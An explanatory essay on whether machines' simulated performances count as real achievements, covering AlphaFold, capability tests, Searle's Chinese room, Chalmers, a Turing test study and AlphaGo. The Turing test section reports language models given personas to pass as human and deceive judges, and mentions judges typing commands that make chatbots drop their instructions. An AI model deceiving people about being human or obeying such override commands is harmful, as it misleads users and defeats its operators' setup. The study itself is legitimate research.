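# Whether simulated performance counts as real achievement in claims about what machines can do

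## What is being claimed when a machine is said to have done the impossible

Since at least the 1960s, people have announced that a computer can now do something that seemed to require a human mind, or seemed impossible, and others have replied that the computer only simulates doing it. They have had this argument about chess, conversation, mathematics, programming and driving. Much of it is about words. "Simulated" has several meanings, "can" is vague, and "solved" depends on which problem the speaker has in mind, so anyone judging such a claim has to work out first what it means.

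Protein folding is a well-documented case. Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and what a protein does depends largely on its three-dimensional shape. On 30 November 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, announced that AlphaFold 2, the latest version of its program, could compute that shape from a protein's chemical make-up. The program had just won CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have not yet published. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) called the program a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge and credited that verdict to the contest's organisers. "Impossible" here meant something like "not for a long time". Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted.

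CASP's press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), quotes a narrower claim by Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, that the problem was "largely solved for single proteins". This left the problem open for groups of proteins that work together in cells. MIT Technology Review's headline from the same day, *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020), omits both "largely" and "for single proteins".

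Two days later the structural biologist Stephen Curry replied on the blog site Occam's Typewriter (2020) that protein folding was not solved. He wrote that about a third of the predictions fell short of laboratory accuracy and that the atomic positions were too imprecise for designing drugs. He added that a program that learns from known structures might do worse on unfamiliar ones, and that it could not yet reliably handle proteins that belong to larger complexes. Ten days after that he sent his readers to a longer assessment by the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who thought one version of the problem was solved. Curry objected to the accuracy and scope of AlphaFold's predictions, and never complained that it had merely simulated folding.

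### Three questions about a protein

A protein starts as a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty standard kinds. Their order is the protein's sequence, which biologists can now read cheaply from DNA. In water the chain folds into a particular compact shape, its native structure, in many cases within a thousandth of a second. Measuring that structure in a laboratory, for instance by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, typically takes weeks or months and sometimes years.

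In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues published an experiment suggesting that a protein's shape could be predicted from its amino acid sequence. They unfolded an enzyme, ribonuclease, with chemicals, then removed the chemicals and found that the chain returned to its working shape unaided. The information that fixes the shape must therefore be in the sequence. Some proteins never settle into one shape and others fold only with a partner, but for most proteins the sequence determines a definite shape. Anfinsen's finding leaves open how to work out that shape. One can try to follow the chain's motions as it folds, or ignore the motions and look for the relation between sequences and finished shapes. AlphaFold, which DeepMind trained on about 170,000 measured structures, takes the second approach.

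It is possible to know what shape a protein chain folds into without knowing how it gets there, or why it takes that shape and not another. The phrase "protein-folding problem" covers all of this. *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?* (McDonough, 2024) splits the problem into the physical forces that fold the chain, the speed of folding, and the prediction of shape from sequence, and reports that only the prediction has been solved. DeepMind's announcement uses the phrase in two senses. It defines the problem as working out what shapes proteins fold into, then quotes John Moult, CASP's co-founder, describing it as "how do proteins fold up".

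AlphaFold addresses DeepMind's version of the problem, which is to predict a protein's final shape. AlQuraishi, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), judged that version solved for ordinary single chains and called the folding process "a completely different problem", one that might take five years or a hundred to solve. Folding@home, a project that simulates the motion of proteins on volunteers' computers, took much the same view. Researchers call predicting the final shape "structure prediction" and the physical process "protein folding", and much of the quarrel comes from using "protein folding" for the prediction.

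### What "simulated" can mean

A simulation reproduces some features of another process or performance and leaves out others. Calling something "only a simulation" therefore conveys very little unless the speaker says which features are missing.

A weather model reproduces how pressure, temperature and wind change from hour to hour, but nothing inside the computer gets wet. That doesn't matter to forecasters, who want the numbers, though the philosopher John Searle used the point to argue against the idea that running the right program is enough for having a mind. Molecular dynamics simulates protein folding in the same sense, computing the motion of atoms step by step from the forces between them. AlphaFold predicts the folded structure without simulating the path the chain takes to reach it, so it is wrong to say that it "only simulated folding".

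When people say that a chatbot simulates conversation or reasoning, they mean that it imitates a human performance by producing words a person might have used. The dispute is over whether anything in the machine corresponds to understanding the question or to working through the steps it prints.

Other tests stand in for real work. A coding benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks with a scoring rule, simulates a programmer's job. The code a system writes for it is real, but the job is an imitation, with tidy task descriptions and automatic marking. Some test designers work hard to make the resemblance close. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) describe evaluations that require many coordinated steps in order to simulate real-world activities. They also warn that evaluators confuse the score with the quality it was meant to measure.

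*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. A test suite that runs a program on a few inputs is unsound if the program can pass and then fail on another input. A grader that accepts only one exact layout is incomplete because it rejects correct work laid out differently.

Doubts about simulated performance require different evidence depending on what is being simulated. Anyone who doubts a weather model can compare its forecasts with the weather. Judging whether a chatbot reasons requires evidence about how it produces its words, and judging whether a benchmark result reflects real ability requires evidence from actual work. Both of these last two doubts apply to a language model that passes a coding test, because the model imitates what programmers write and the test imitates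 their work.

### Performance, competence and capability

When a language model gives the right answer to a sum, that is a performance, meaning what a system does on a particular occasion or test. Whether the model can add is a question about competence, the underlying ability that a performance may or may not reveal. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965. Performance can overstate or understate competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who fails a psychological test because she does not understand how the question is worded. Similarly, *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) mentions a coding task on which the language model GPT-4 seemed to get worse between updates because it had changed how it formatted its code and the scoring rule did not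 handle the new format.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue that a model *can* do something if it reliably succeeds at it in some set of circumstances. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Judging one vase correctly wouldn't show that he can, because he might have guessed. Success has to be reliable, since even an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks every word at random could output any correct answer by luck, and nobody would say that it can do arithmetic. But the definition can't require success everywhere, because Kevin could fail in a badly lit room and still have the skill.

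That is still too permissive. Kevin might have seen these vases before, with their labels, and memorised them. Or he might be sorting them by condition, and in this batch the battered ones happen to be the fakes. Either way, he gets a perfect score without being able to detect forgeries. Similarly, if a model told to output 57 whatever anyone asks is then asked for 23 + 34, its answer is right by coincidence, and it has not added anything.

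Harding and Sharadin's repair is to put in an "if". A model has a capability when there is some set of conditions under which, across the relevant range of questions, it reliably succeeds if it tries. They do not mean that the model has a will. A model counts as trying to add when adding is the best explanation of its output, and they propose a behavioural check for that:

- Change something that matters to the task, such as 23 to 24, and the output should change.
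- Change something that doesn't matter, such as writing "plus" for the plus sign, and the output should stay the same.

A model told to output 57 fails as soon as the numbers change. A tester then discards the outputs that were not attempts and checks how reliably the rest succeed. If very few remain, the conclusion is weak.

Because the definition requires success under only *some* set of conditions, one failure proves little, and a critic who denies a capability should have looked hard for a way of asking that works. Anyone who claims a capability has to state the conditions, because generous ones can do part of the task for the machine. It also matters which machine they mean. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained core as the language model and treat the prompt and the surrounding software as conditions, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that the larger system can have an ability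 that the bare model lacks. They cite the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which added steps for reasoning and checking turned failed coordination into reasonable play. AlphaFold's conditions include a list of related sequences, which it uses along with the protein's own, and AlQuraishi was careful to mention the list when he described what the program could do.

This account has two limits. First, someone who has memorised the answers lacks the general ability but may have all the ability a particular job needs. Kevin could earn a living working for an auctioneer who only shows him vases he has seen before. Second, the check looks only at behaviour, so, as Harding and Sharadin concede, it cannot separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions. Understanding language and being very sensitive to which words occur together may be such a pair. The check won't settle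 which of these a machine has, but it can probably show whether the machine will get the next sum right.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses "capability" differently. It defines accuracy as the chance of a right answer in a single attempt, and capability as the chance of at least one right answer in *k* attempts. If the chance on one attempt is *p*, the chance over *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which rises quickly as *k* grows. For example, a model that answers 23 + 34 with a random whole number from 50 to 60 is right one time in eleven, but over ten attempts it gives 57 at least once about 61 per cent of the time. Such a figure is meaningful when a right answer is easy to recognise, as with a proof that a computer can check, but otherwise it overstates what the machine can do.

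An average score can blur the same distinction. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an invented model that solves nine tasks out of ten on every attempt, a pass rate of 90 per cent. If the rate falls to 60 per cent, the model may now solve six tasks every time and the other four never, so it has lost three abilities. Or it may still solve each of the nine tasks, but only on some attempts, so it has become unreliable without losing any abilities. An employer might find both models equally useless, but the two failures need different repairs and support different predictions about the next version.

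### Moving the standard after the result

In *Machines Who Think* (2004), the historian Pamela McCorduck described the AI effect, which she called an odd paradox. Once a program solves a problem, people stop counting that problem as evidence of intelligence, so AI researchers are left with the problems they have not solved yet. Chess is the usual example. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics answered that it had relied on brute force. Reading printed text was also once a core problem of the field, and software that does it is now an ordinary office tool.

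Deep Blue's victory showed that a machine can beat a world chess champion by searching through enormous numbers of moves, so critics could fairly conclude that chess was a worse test of intelligence than it had seemed. But they undermine this argument if they make it only after the match and name no other test, because then no result could ever count against them.

The opposite mistake is called the ELIZA effect, after a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by rephrasing the user's own statements. Users began to credit the program with understanding, and this effect can persist even in people who know how simple the program is. Sherry Turkle, the sociologist who popularised the term, noticed that many users avoided questions they knew would confuse the program, which made their conversations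 an easier test of its abilities.

Researchers are prone to two opposite errors, described by van Duijn and colleagues. Anthropomorphism is reading human qualities into a machine's output too easily. Anthropodenial, a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal, is dismissing an ability because the creature or machine did not acquire it in a recognisably human way. Holding a machine to standards that people would also fail to meet is anthropodenial too.

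Both errors are easiest to make when the judge already knows the result and can pick a standard to fit it. Judges can guard against this by writing down beforehand which system is being tested, on what task, under what conditions, and what score would count as success. A standard set beforehand can still turn out to be unsound, and critics should then be free to replace it, provided they name the replacement before the next system is tested.

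By 2020, CASP had most of the terms for judging success in place. The organisers kept the target shapes hidden, used a fixed scoring method, and had a rough, informal threshold for matching laboratory work. But nobody had agreed on what would count as solving "protein folding". AlQuraishi listed what an agreement would have needed to cover: single chains or whole complexes, final shapes or folding pathways, whether a method may use related sequences, how small the errors must be, and whether a solution has to handle every unusual case or only most of them. He thought the word "solution" was justified, though part of him wished nobody had used it. If those points had been agreed in advance, most of Curry's objections would have been either clearly right or clearly irrelevant.

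## When a simulation of something is the thing itself

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer might reply to questions as well as any person and still understand none of them, because simulating understanding is different from having it. Greater accuracy could have resolved most of Stephen Curry's objections to AlphaFold, but no improvement in a program could resolve Searle's. He was responding to Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories, such as one about a visit to a restaurant, by consulting stored outlines of what usually happens there. Some AI researchers held that such programs literally understood the stories.

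### The room and the fire

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a book of instructions in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside push Chinese characters under the door, and he looks up their shapes in the book and follows its instructions for which characters to push back. He doesn't know that the characters coming in are questions and the ones he sends out are sensible answers. The people outside conclude that somebody in the room speaks Chinese.

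*The Chinese Room Argument*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reduces his reasoning to three steps:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding, then some program for Chinese would give an understanding of Chinese to anything that ran it.
2. Searle could run that program by hand and still not understand Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough.

Searle called the view he was attacking "strong AI". He accepted using computers to model the mind, and he thought machines could think, since he counted the brain as a thinking machine. He held that brains produce understanding through their biology, and that a program leaves the biology out because it is only a set of rules for rearranging symbols.

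Searle also argued that making a simulation more detailed would not help. Nobody expects a computer model of a large fire to burn down the neighbourhood, so he saw no reason to expect a model of understanding to understand anything. He called producing the thing itself "duplication", as opposed to simulation. The fire example shows only that some simulations lack the main property of what they simulate. Extending the point to understanding requires a reason to think that understanding is like fire in this respect. The Chinese room is supposed to provide that reason, so the extension depends heavily on whether the room argument works.

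Searle reported that the most common reply to the Chinese room argument was the systems reply. It holds that the man in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, including the book, the characters and any notes he makes, understands Chinese. Searle responded by supposing that the man memorises the book and does all the work in his head. The man could then leave the room and hold conversations in the street. He would contain the whole system, but Searle argued that he still wouldn't understand Chinese, including simple words such as the one for hamburger.

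The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block answered that the memorised program might amount to a second mind in the same head. Cole suggested asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers will not be about Searle, because his height, memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his ignorance is not evidence that nobody does. This seems right, and it means that the first of the three steps is too strong. A defender of strong AI need only hold that running the program produces understanding somewhere, whether or not the person running it understands anything. But Cole's reply doesn't show that there is any understanding in the room.

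Other critics accepted Searle's conclusion about the room but proposed giving the computer a body, with cameras and arms, so that it could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle replied that the camera's signals would only give the man in the room more symbols to rearrange.

### Simulated diamonds and synthetic diamonds

Fire is also a selective example, because simulating many other activities produces the real result. A program that imitates a clerk adding up a column of figures produces the total. If a program imitates a mathematician writing a proof, and each line follows from the lines before it, the result is a proof.

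In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), the philosopher John Haugeland distinguished simulated diamonds, which are fakes, from synthetic diamonds, which are real diamonds made in a factory. "Artificial" can mean either, and Haugeland thought AI researchers were really after synthetic intelligence. A jeweller can tell the two kinds of diamond apart because everyone agrees that a diamond is carbon atoms in a particular crystal arrangement, but Searle and his critics don't agree on what understanding is.

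Searle proposed a test: to have a mind, a machine must duplicate the causal powers of the brain. Liz Gutiérrez (2009), in *Simulando a Searle*, argues that this is ambiguous. It may mean only that whatever produces a mind must have the power to produce a mind, which is true by definition and excludes nothing. Or it may mean that a mind must come from the same causes that produce ours, but there is no reason to assume that, since most things can come about in more than one way. The test still lacks a way to tell which properties depend on a particular material.

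### Chalmers's criterion

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), the philosopher David Chalmers starts from what he calls the causal topology of a system, the pattern in which its parts affect one another, regardless of what they are made of. A property is an organisational invariant if it survives every change that keeps this pattern intact, such as moving or stretching the system, swapping a small part for another that does the same job, or replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one.

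Most properties of a thing depend on more than the pattern of interactions among its parts. An aeroplane on the ground can have the same pattern as it had in the air, but it is no longer flying. If someone gradually replaced a stomach with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same pattern, at some point it would stop digesting food. A tube of toothpaste is no longer a tube of toothpaste if it is filled with peanut butter instead, even if its parts interact in the same pattern.

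A computer is a physical system whose circuits affect one another. If its program is suitably designed, they interact in the same pattern as the parts of whatever it models. The simulation therefore has any property that depends only on that pattern, and can only imitate the rest. Chalmers calls properties that depend only on the pattern organisational invariants, and says that a simulation replicates them. He replies to Searle's example of a simulated fire, which burns nothing, that being a fire is obviously not an organisational invariant, but having a mind may well be.

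Chalmers holds that a machine carries out a given computation only if its physical states correspond to the states of the computation and each state reliably leads to the right next one, even in situations that never arise. The imaginary model that outputs 57 whatever anyone asks fails this requirement, and Harding and Sharadin's check of changing the numbers is a practical way to test whether a model meets it.

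The condition also deals with another of Searle's complaints, that under some interpretation the wall of his room could count as running a word processor. A computation with a thousand components, each with ten possible values, has 10^1000 possible states, and every one of them has to lead to the right next state. Someone could label the molecules of a wall afterward to fit a single run, but the wall wouldn't behave correctly across all the runs that might have happened.

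In *The Virtual and the Real* (2018), Chalmers applied the criterion to objects in virtual reality. A virtual calculator is a calculator if it reproduces the workings of one and is not just a picture, and a virtual library is a library. A virtual kitten is not a kitten, though Chalmers insists that it is a real digital object. He also extended the criterion to things that depend on minds as well as on causal patterns, so virtual boredom is boredom as long as somebody is actually bored.

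Writing in *Virtual Reality*, the game researcher Jesper Juul (2019) disagreed about the calculator. He points out that people use desk calculators as paperweights and could spread marmalade with them, while a virtual one only calculates. Every virtual object leaves out most of what the original can do. This is true, but it is less damaging to Chalmers than it looks, because the criterion applies to one property at a time. A virtual calculator can meet it for calculating without meeting it for everything that a desk calculator is, so one has to name the property first.

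*Against virtual inflationism* proposes a stricter criterion than Chalmers's, under which a virtual version of something counts as the real thing only if that thing is social or rule-based. The two criteria give the same result for sums and chess, which consist of following rules. They may differ on minds, which would meet the stricter criterion only if thinking is itself a matter of rules.

### Six cases

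A simulation of addition is real addition, because a device adds two numbers if its output depends on them in the right way, whether it uses beads, gears or transistors. Searle himself remarked that an adding machine understands nothing, which is probably true, but it can add without understanding.

A chess move passes this test too. Something counts as a move because of its place in the rules of the game, and people have played by post and by telegraph. When Deep Blue played Kasparov, an IBM employee moved the pieces for it, and nobody suggested that those were simulated moves. In 1948 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person could carry out without knowing that they were about a game. People can disagree about whether that person, the instructions, or the two together count as knowing chess,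 just as with Searle's room, but the moves would be legal either way and could win the game.

A simulated storm is not a storm, because nothing inside a weather model gets wet. Simulated digestion is not digestion either, because digestion means breaking down food to release energy. *The Virtual Isn’t Real* argues that fooling someone's senses does nothing for their need to eat. A machine can digest food, but it has to carry out the chemistry, because computation alone is not enough. An enzyme in a heated flask will break down a piece of meat, and this is real digestion outside a body, just as a factory-made diamond is a real diamond.

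Like digestion, protein folding is a physical process, so simulating it is not the same as carrying it out. It happens to a chain of atoms, and however closely a molecular dynamics program follows the chain's movements, it produces no protein. But an artificial protein can really fold, just as a synthetic diamond is a real diamond. In 1969 the chemists Bernd Gutte and Bruce Merrifield joined amino acids in the laboratory to make an enzyme with the activity of ribonuclease, the protein that Anfinsen had unfolded. The enzyme could work only if its chain folded.

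A program can state a protein's shape just as a crystallographer can, by listing the position of each atom. The list is correct if the protein has that shape. Correctness is not quite an organisational invariant, because it depends on the protein as well as on whatever produced the list. Chalmers makes the same exception for knowledge, which depends partly on how the world is. But Searle's complaint was about what the producer is made of, and correctness doesn't depend on that. A correct list from AlphaFold is a real statement of the shape, not a simulated one, although it leaves out how the chain folds into that shape.

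A forecast from a storm model is a real forecast, even though the modeled storm is not a real storm. Similarly, it can be literally true that a computer has worked out a protein's shape, but saying that it "has folded a protein" is at best a loose way of speaking.

### Where the criterion is in dispute

People disagree about how the criterion applies to understanding. Chalmers divides mental properties into two sorts. He defines some, like learning and belief, by how they arise from other states and lead to behaviour, and these meet the criterion almost by definition. Conscious experience is harder because what matters is how it feels.

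Chalmers uses a thought experiment to argue that experience, too, depends on causal organisation rather than material. Suppose a silicon copy of a brain, organised identically, had different experiences because of its material. If the brain's neurons were replaced one at a time with chips that do the same job, there would have to be two stages that differ in less than a tenth of the brain and yet have different experiences. Both versions of the differing part could then be installed in one head, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch might turn an experience of red into one of blue, but the person would behave exactly as before and never notice, because the causal pattern is the same in both positions. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the experience would not change.

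The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who has defended Searle since the 1980s, was not persuaded. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) argues that a computer can simulate thinking without thinking, just as it can simulate a furnace without heating a house. If feeling is a physical effect like heat, then the person with the switch says nothing only because Chalmers has stipulated that behaviour stays the same. Harnad seems to be right that this stipulation can't settle the matter. But his own position has the uncomfortable consequence that people could lose their feelings entirely and go on describing them.

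Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only machines that share the brain's causal organisation, either neuron by neuron or at some coarser level that still determines how the machine produces its behaviour. Language models weren't built that way. They learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and whether they develop something organised like human understanding along the way is an open question. So Chalmers's criterion doesn't support the inference that a chatbot understands because it talks like a person. Chalmers himself rejects that inference, citing Block's example of a giant table that stores a reply to everything anyone might say, which would talk like a person while only looking up replies.

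Conversation is hard to classify for the same reason. Chatbots converse if conversation only means exchanging sentences that fit one another, but if both parties must mean what they say, a chatbot would need a mind to converse. Chalmers counts a chat between friends through their avatars in a virtual world as a real conversation, but both friends have minds, and a chatbot may not.

### The Turing test

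Thirty years before Searle's paper, Turing tried to avoid this sort of dispute. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. In its original form, a man and a woman answer typed questions from someone in another room, who has to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version now called the Turing test, a machine and a person both try to convince a judge that they are the human. Turing accepted behaviour as evidence of thought because it is the only evidence we have that other people think. He argued that if we won't credit a machine with thought until we can feel its thoughts, we shouldn't credit other people with it either.

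Searle's Chinese room is designed to pass the Turing test, so anyone who accepts his argument must reject the test as proof of understanding. Chalmers agrees with Turing that what a system is made of doesn't matter, and with Searle that behaviour isn't enough.

The test was still worth running. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants. In each game, a judge spent up to five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then chose which one they thought was human. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games.

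Two of the machines were recent language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each played under two sets of instructions. The short version told the model to convince the judge that it was human. The longer one added the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, omits full stops and apostrophes, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't know much about the world. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included the 1966 chatbot ELIZA and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, which played without the persona. The table gives the percentage of games in which judges picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50.

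| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

A result near 50% is weak evidence by itself, since inattentive judges would produce it too. The test included ELIZA to check for this. The judges usually identified it as a machine, so they could tell people from machines when the difference was large enough.

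If the judges had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from the human participants, they should have picked each about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, so they noticed a real difference but misinterpreted it, because GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a human better than the human participants did.

Turing forecast that by about the year 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Judges were right 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona. Even without the persona, they were right only 64 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 and 62 per cent against Llama, over the two groups together. These results are within Turing's limit, though they came about 25 years after the date he gave. Judges were right more than 70 per cent of the time against ELIZA and GPT-4o.

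The experiment settled a long dispute by showing that a machine can stand in for a stranger in a short text chat without ordinary judges noticing. Jones and Bergen call this substitutability, and it matters to anyone worried about fraud, whatever they think of Searle.

It is much weaker evidence of intelligence. Turing imagined judges who asked for sonnets, sums and chess moves, but only about 12 per cent of these games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Small talk was far more common, and the median game had eight messages. When judges explained their choices, they mentioned writing style more than anything else. Some took a lack of knowledge as a sign that the witness was human, and they were right more often than most. This is presumably part of why the persona worked, since it instructed the model to hide what it knew. Turing saw that a machine might need to do this,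 and in his sample exchange the witness takes about thirty seconds to do an addition and gets it wrong.

Superficial tricks might explain the whole result, although Jones and Bergen argue that they cannot, because the machine had to seem more human than an actual person in every game it won. A real person may not say anything very distinctive in eight short messages, and the right slang could be enough to tip the choice. Jones and Bergen do conclude that the test measures how human a system seems rather than directly measuring intelligence.

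The judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre or typed the sort of command that makes a chatbot drop its instructions, but few of them tried either. Trained judges might therefore do much better, and Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert judges and rewards for right answers. Those changes would show how far the imitation holds up, but they would not answer Searle's argument, because he assumed that his room could pass.

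## Whether a machine can be credited with an achievement

A passenger flown to the summit of Everest by helicopter really is on the summit, but only a climber who walked up has achieved something. Similarly, a program's wins at a board game are real wins, but that doesn't settle whether they are the program's achievements.

Philosophers who discuss this often start from Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015). Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, a post about the book, opens with running a marathon and writing a novel. On her account an achievement consists of a process and a product. They can be separate, like years of research and the cure that comes out of them, or the same, as in a marathon. She adds two conditions:

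- The process is difficult. Bradford measures difficulty by effort, so proving a hard theorem can be an achievement, but adding 3 and 5 normally isn't.
- The process competently causes the product, which means roughly that the person knows what they are doing. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket gets rich without achieving it.

Bradford also thinks achievements are valuable in themselves, apart from any good their products do. Of two equally good novels, she sees more value in the one whose author overcame great hardship to write it. She argues that effort exercises the will, competence exercises reason, and using both well is part of a good human life. Philosophers call this kind of view perfectionism.

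### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (Scientific American, 2016) ranked Lee among the world's top handful of players.

In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that baffled Lee and the commentators. According to an article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, the program had calculated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose that move. DeepMind's David Silver said that AlphaGo "really discovered this for itself", through introspection and analysis. "Introspection" is a generous word for looking ahead through possible continuations and estimating the chance of winning from each, but nobody at DeepMind had told the program to play there.

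Kieval (2023), in *Artificial achievements*, argues that AlphaGo's victory has the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's account, and that the achievement belongs directly to the program. Kieval emphasises that systems like AlphaGo often succeed through novel, insightful processes that even their designers cannot understand.

In *Artificial Intelligence And Go*, written during the match, Chopra (2016) argued that people can dismiss a machine's performance as imitation only while the imitation has flaws. Once it has none, they should ask why the "real thing" deserves special status. That is a fair point about the quality of AlphaGo's play, but it doesn't settle who deserves credit. The helicopter passenger's position on the summit has no flaws either, even though the passenger didn't climb there.

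### Difficulty without effort

Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, doubts that AlphaGo achieved anything. Learning Go was not difficult for it in any obvious sense, since such a program can play millions of games in the time a person needs for tens or hundreds. Effort also seems to require something to struggle against, and nothing suggests that AlphaGo had an urge to stop like the one a marathon runner has to overcome. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, discuss a definition of effort as overcoming unpleasant experiences of this kind.

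If computation counted as the machine's effort, a badly written program that wastes most of its computing time would achieve more than a good one by winning the same game.

A better defence of AlphaGo is that difficulty need not mean effort. Bradford says that Paganini's caprices are difficult for violinists in general but were not difficult for Jascha Heifetz, who could play them without strain, so his performance counts as an achievement only by the general standard. Other philosophers drop effort and call a task difficult if an average adult would probably fail at it. Beating Lee at Go is then extremely difficult. But so is multiplying two eight-digit numbers in under a second, which a pocket calculator can do, and few people would say that the calculator has achieved anything. If machines can do difficult things this easily, whether they achieve anything has to depend almost entirely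 on their competence.

Karlan argues that AlphaGo's play is not an achievement partly because Go is easy for it, but later in the same paper he argues that achievements need not be difficult for the one who achieves them. His example is an imaginary violinist who comes into existence in a swamp, already a virtuoso, three seconds before going on stage, and plays a concerto flawlessly. If that performance is an achievement, the ease of Go for AlphaGo can't be what disqualifies it.

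### Competence without understanding

Bradford holds that a person causes something competently if they have enough justified true beliefs about how their activity is bringing it about. General beliefs about how the activity works count for more than beliefs about isolated details. An essay in Epoché Magazine illustrates the point with a student who circles the right answer on a test by accident. Most people would hesitate to call this an achievement.

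Karlan objects that AlphaGo and systems like it probably lack the beliefs and desires needed to act for reasons. Unlike Searle, he sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't have them.

AlphaGo has something that resembles beliefs. It estimates how likely each position is to lead to a win, and these estimates determine which move it plays and are accurate enough to beat a champion. They might qualify as beliefs on Chalmers's causal definition, but they are very narrow. Nothing in the program represents what a game is or why anyone would want to win one. How much this matters depends on how much understanding competence requires. People are often competent with little, as when a good driver doesn't know how the engine burns fuel.

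Karlan prefers to define competence by an agent's capacities and dispositions, without requiring true beliefs. This seems to strengthen the case for crediting AlphaGo with its wins, because they came from a stable ability and not from luck. AlphaGo was capable of playing Go in Harding and Sharadin's sense, and the remaining doubt is whether it is an agent.

In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) discusses the practical understanding that lets someone use a tool or a theory to get things done. It requires skills, which people learn for particular tasks and partly control, and people must also be responsible for having those skills. Stuart denies that any current or near-future algorithm has this kind of understanding. AlphaGo's history is consistent with this view, since DeepMind's engineers chose the game and arranged the training, whereas Lee decided to devote his life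 to Go. Kieval therefore has a strong case that AlphaGo did not win by luck, but a weaker case for its competence if competence includes being responsible for one's own abilities.

### An achievement that might be worth nothing

If Kieval is right, Bradford's explanation of why achievements matter runs into trouble, because it rests on distinctively human capacities. AlphaGo's victory would meet her conditions for an achievement but lack what makes achievements valuable. Kieval concludes that some achievements might be valueless and leaves the question open.

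There are at least three ways to respond. One can keep Bradford's theory of value and take the puzzle as evidence that AlphaGo didn't achieve anything. One can accept that some achievements have no value in themselves, which is less strange than it sounds, since a machine's success can still be very useful. Or one can tie the value of achievement less closely to human beings. Karlan argues that if aliens exercised a rational will just as people do, human wills would be no less worth perfecting. His example also suggests that a rational will could be valuable in a creature that isn't human, but this supports crediting AlphaGo with an achievement only if AlphaGo has such a will.

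Sharadin (2023), in *Coopting Artificial Achievement*, starts from the value that machine achievements, such as predicting protein structures and playing Go, create for everyone else. Sharadin welcomes these achievements as a source of public value. One person can enjoy this value without leaving less for others, and nobody can be excluded from it. For example, a published protein structure is useful to a biologist whether or not the program that predicted it has a will.

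### Dividing the credit

Danaher and Nyholm argue that AlphaGo's programmers created the machine and supervised its use but were not meaningfully responsible for its particular winning moves. The program had extracted its strategies from earlier games, and some of those strategies surprised its programmers.

Much of the difficulty disappears if one identifies the product before assigning credit for it. The engineers' product was a program that could beat Lee, and building it was a clear achievement, difficult and competently done. The move in game two was a different product, and they cannot claim to have found it. The games AlphaGo learned from were the achievements of the people who played them. Those players also helped make the victory possible, but they neither intended it nor knew about it, so they did not competently cause it. Similarly, the scientists who measured the structures AlphaFold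 learned from achieved each measurement and deserve acknowledgement for what others built on it, but they did not make AlphaFold's predictions.

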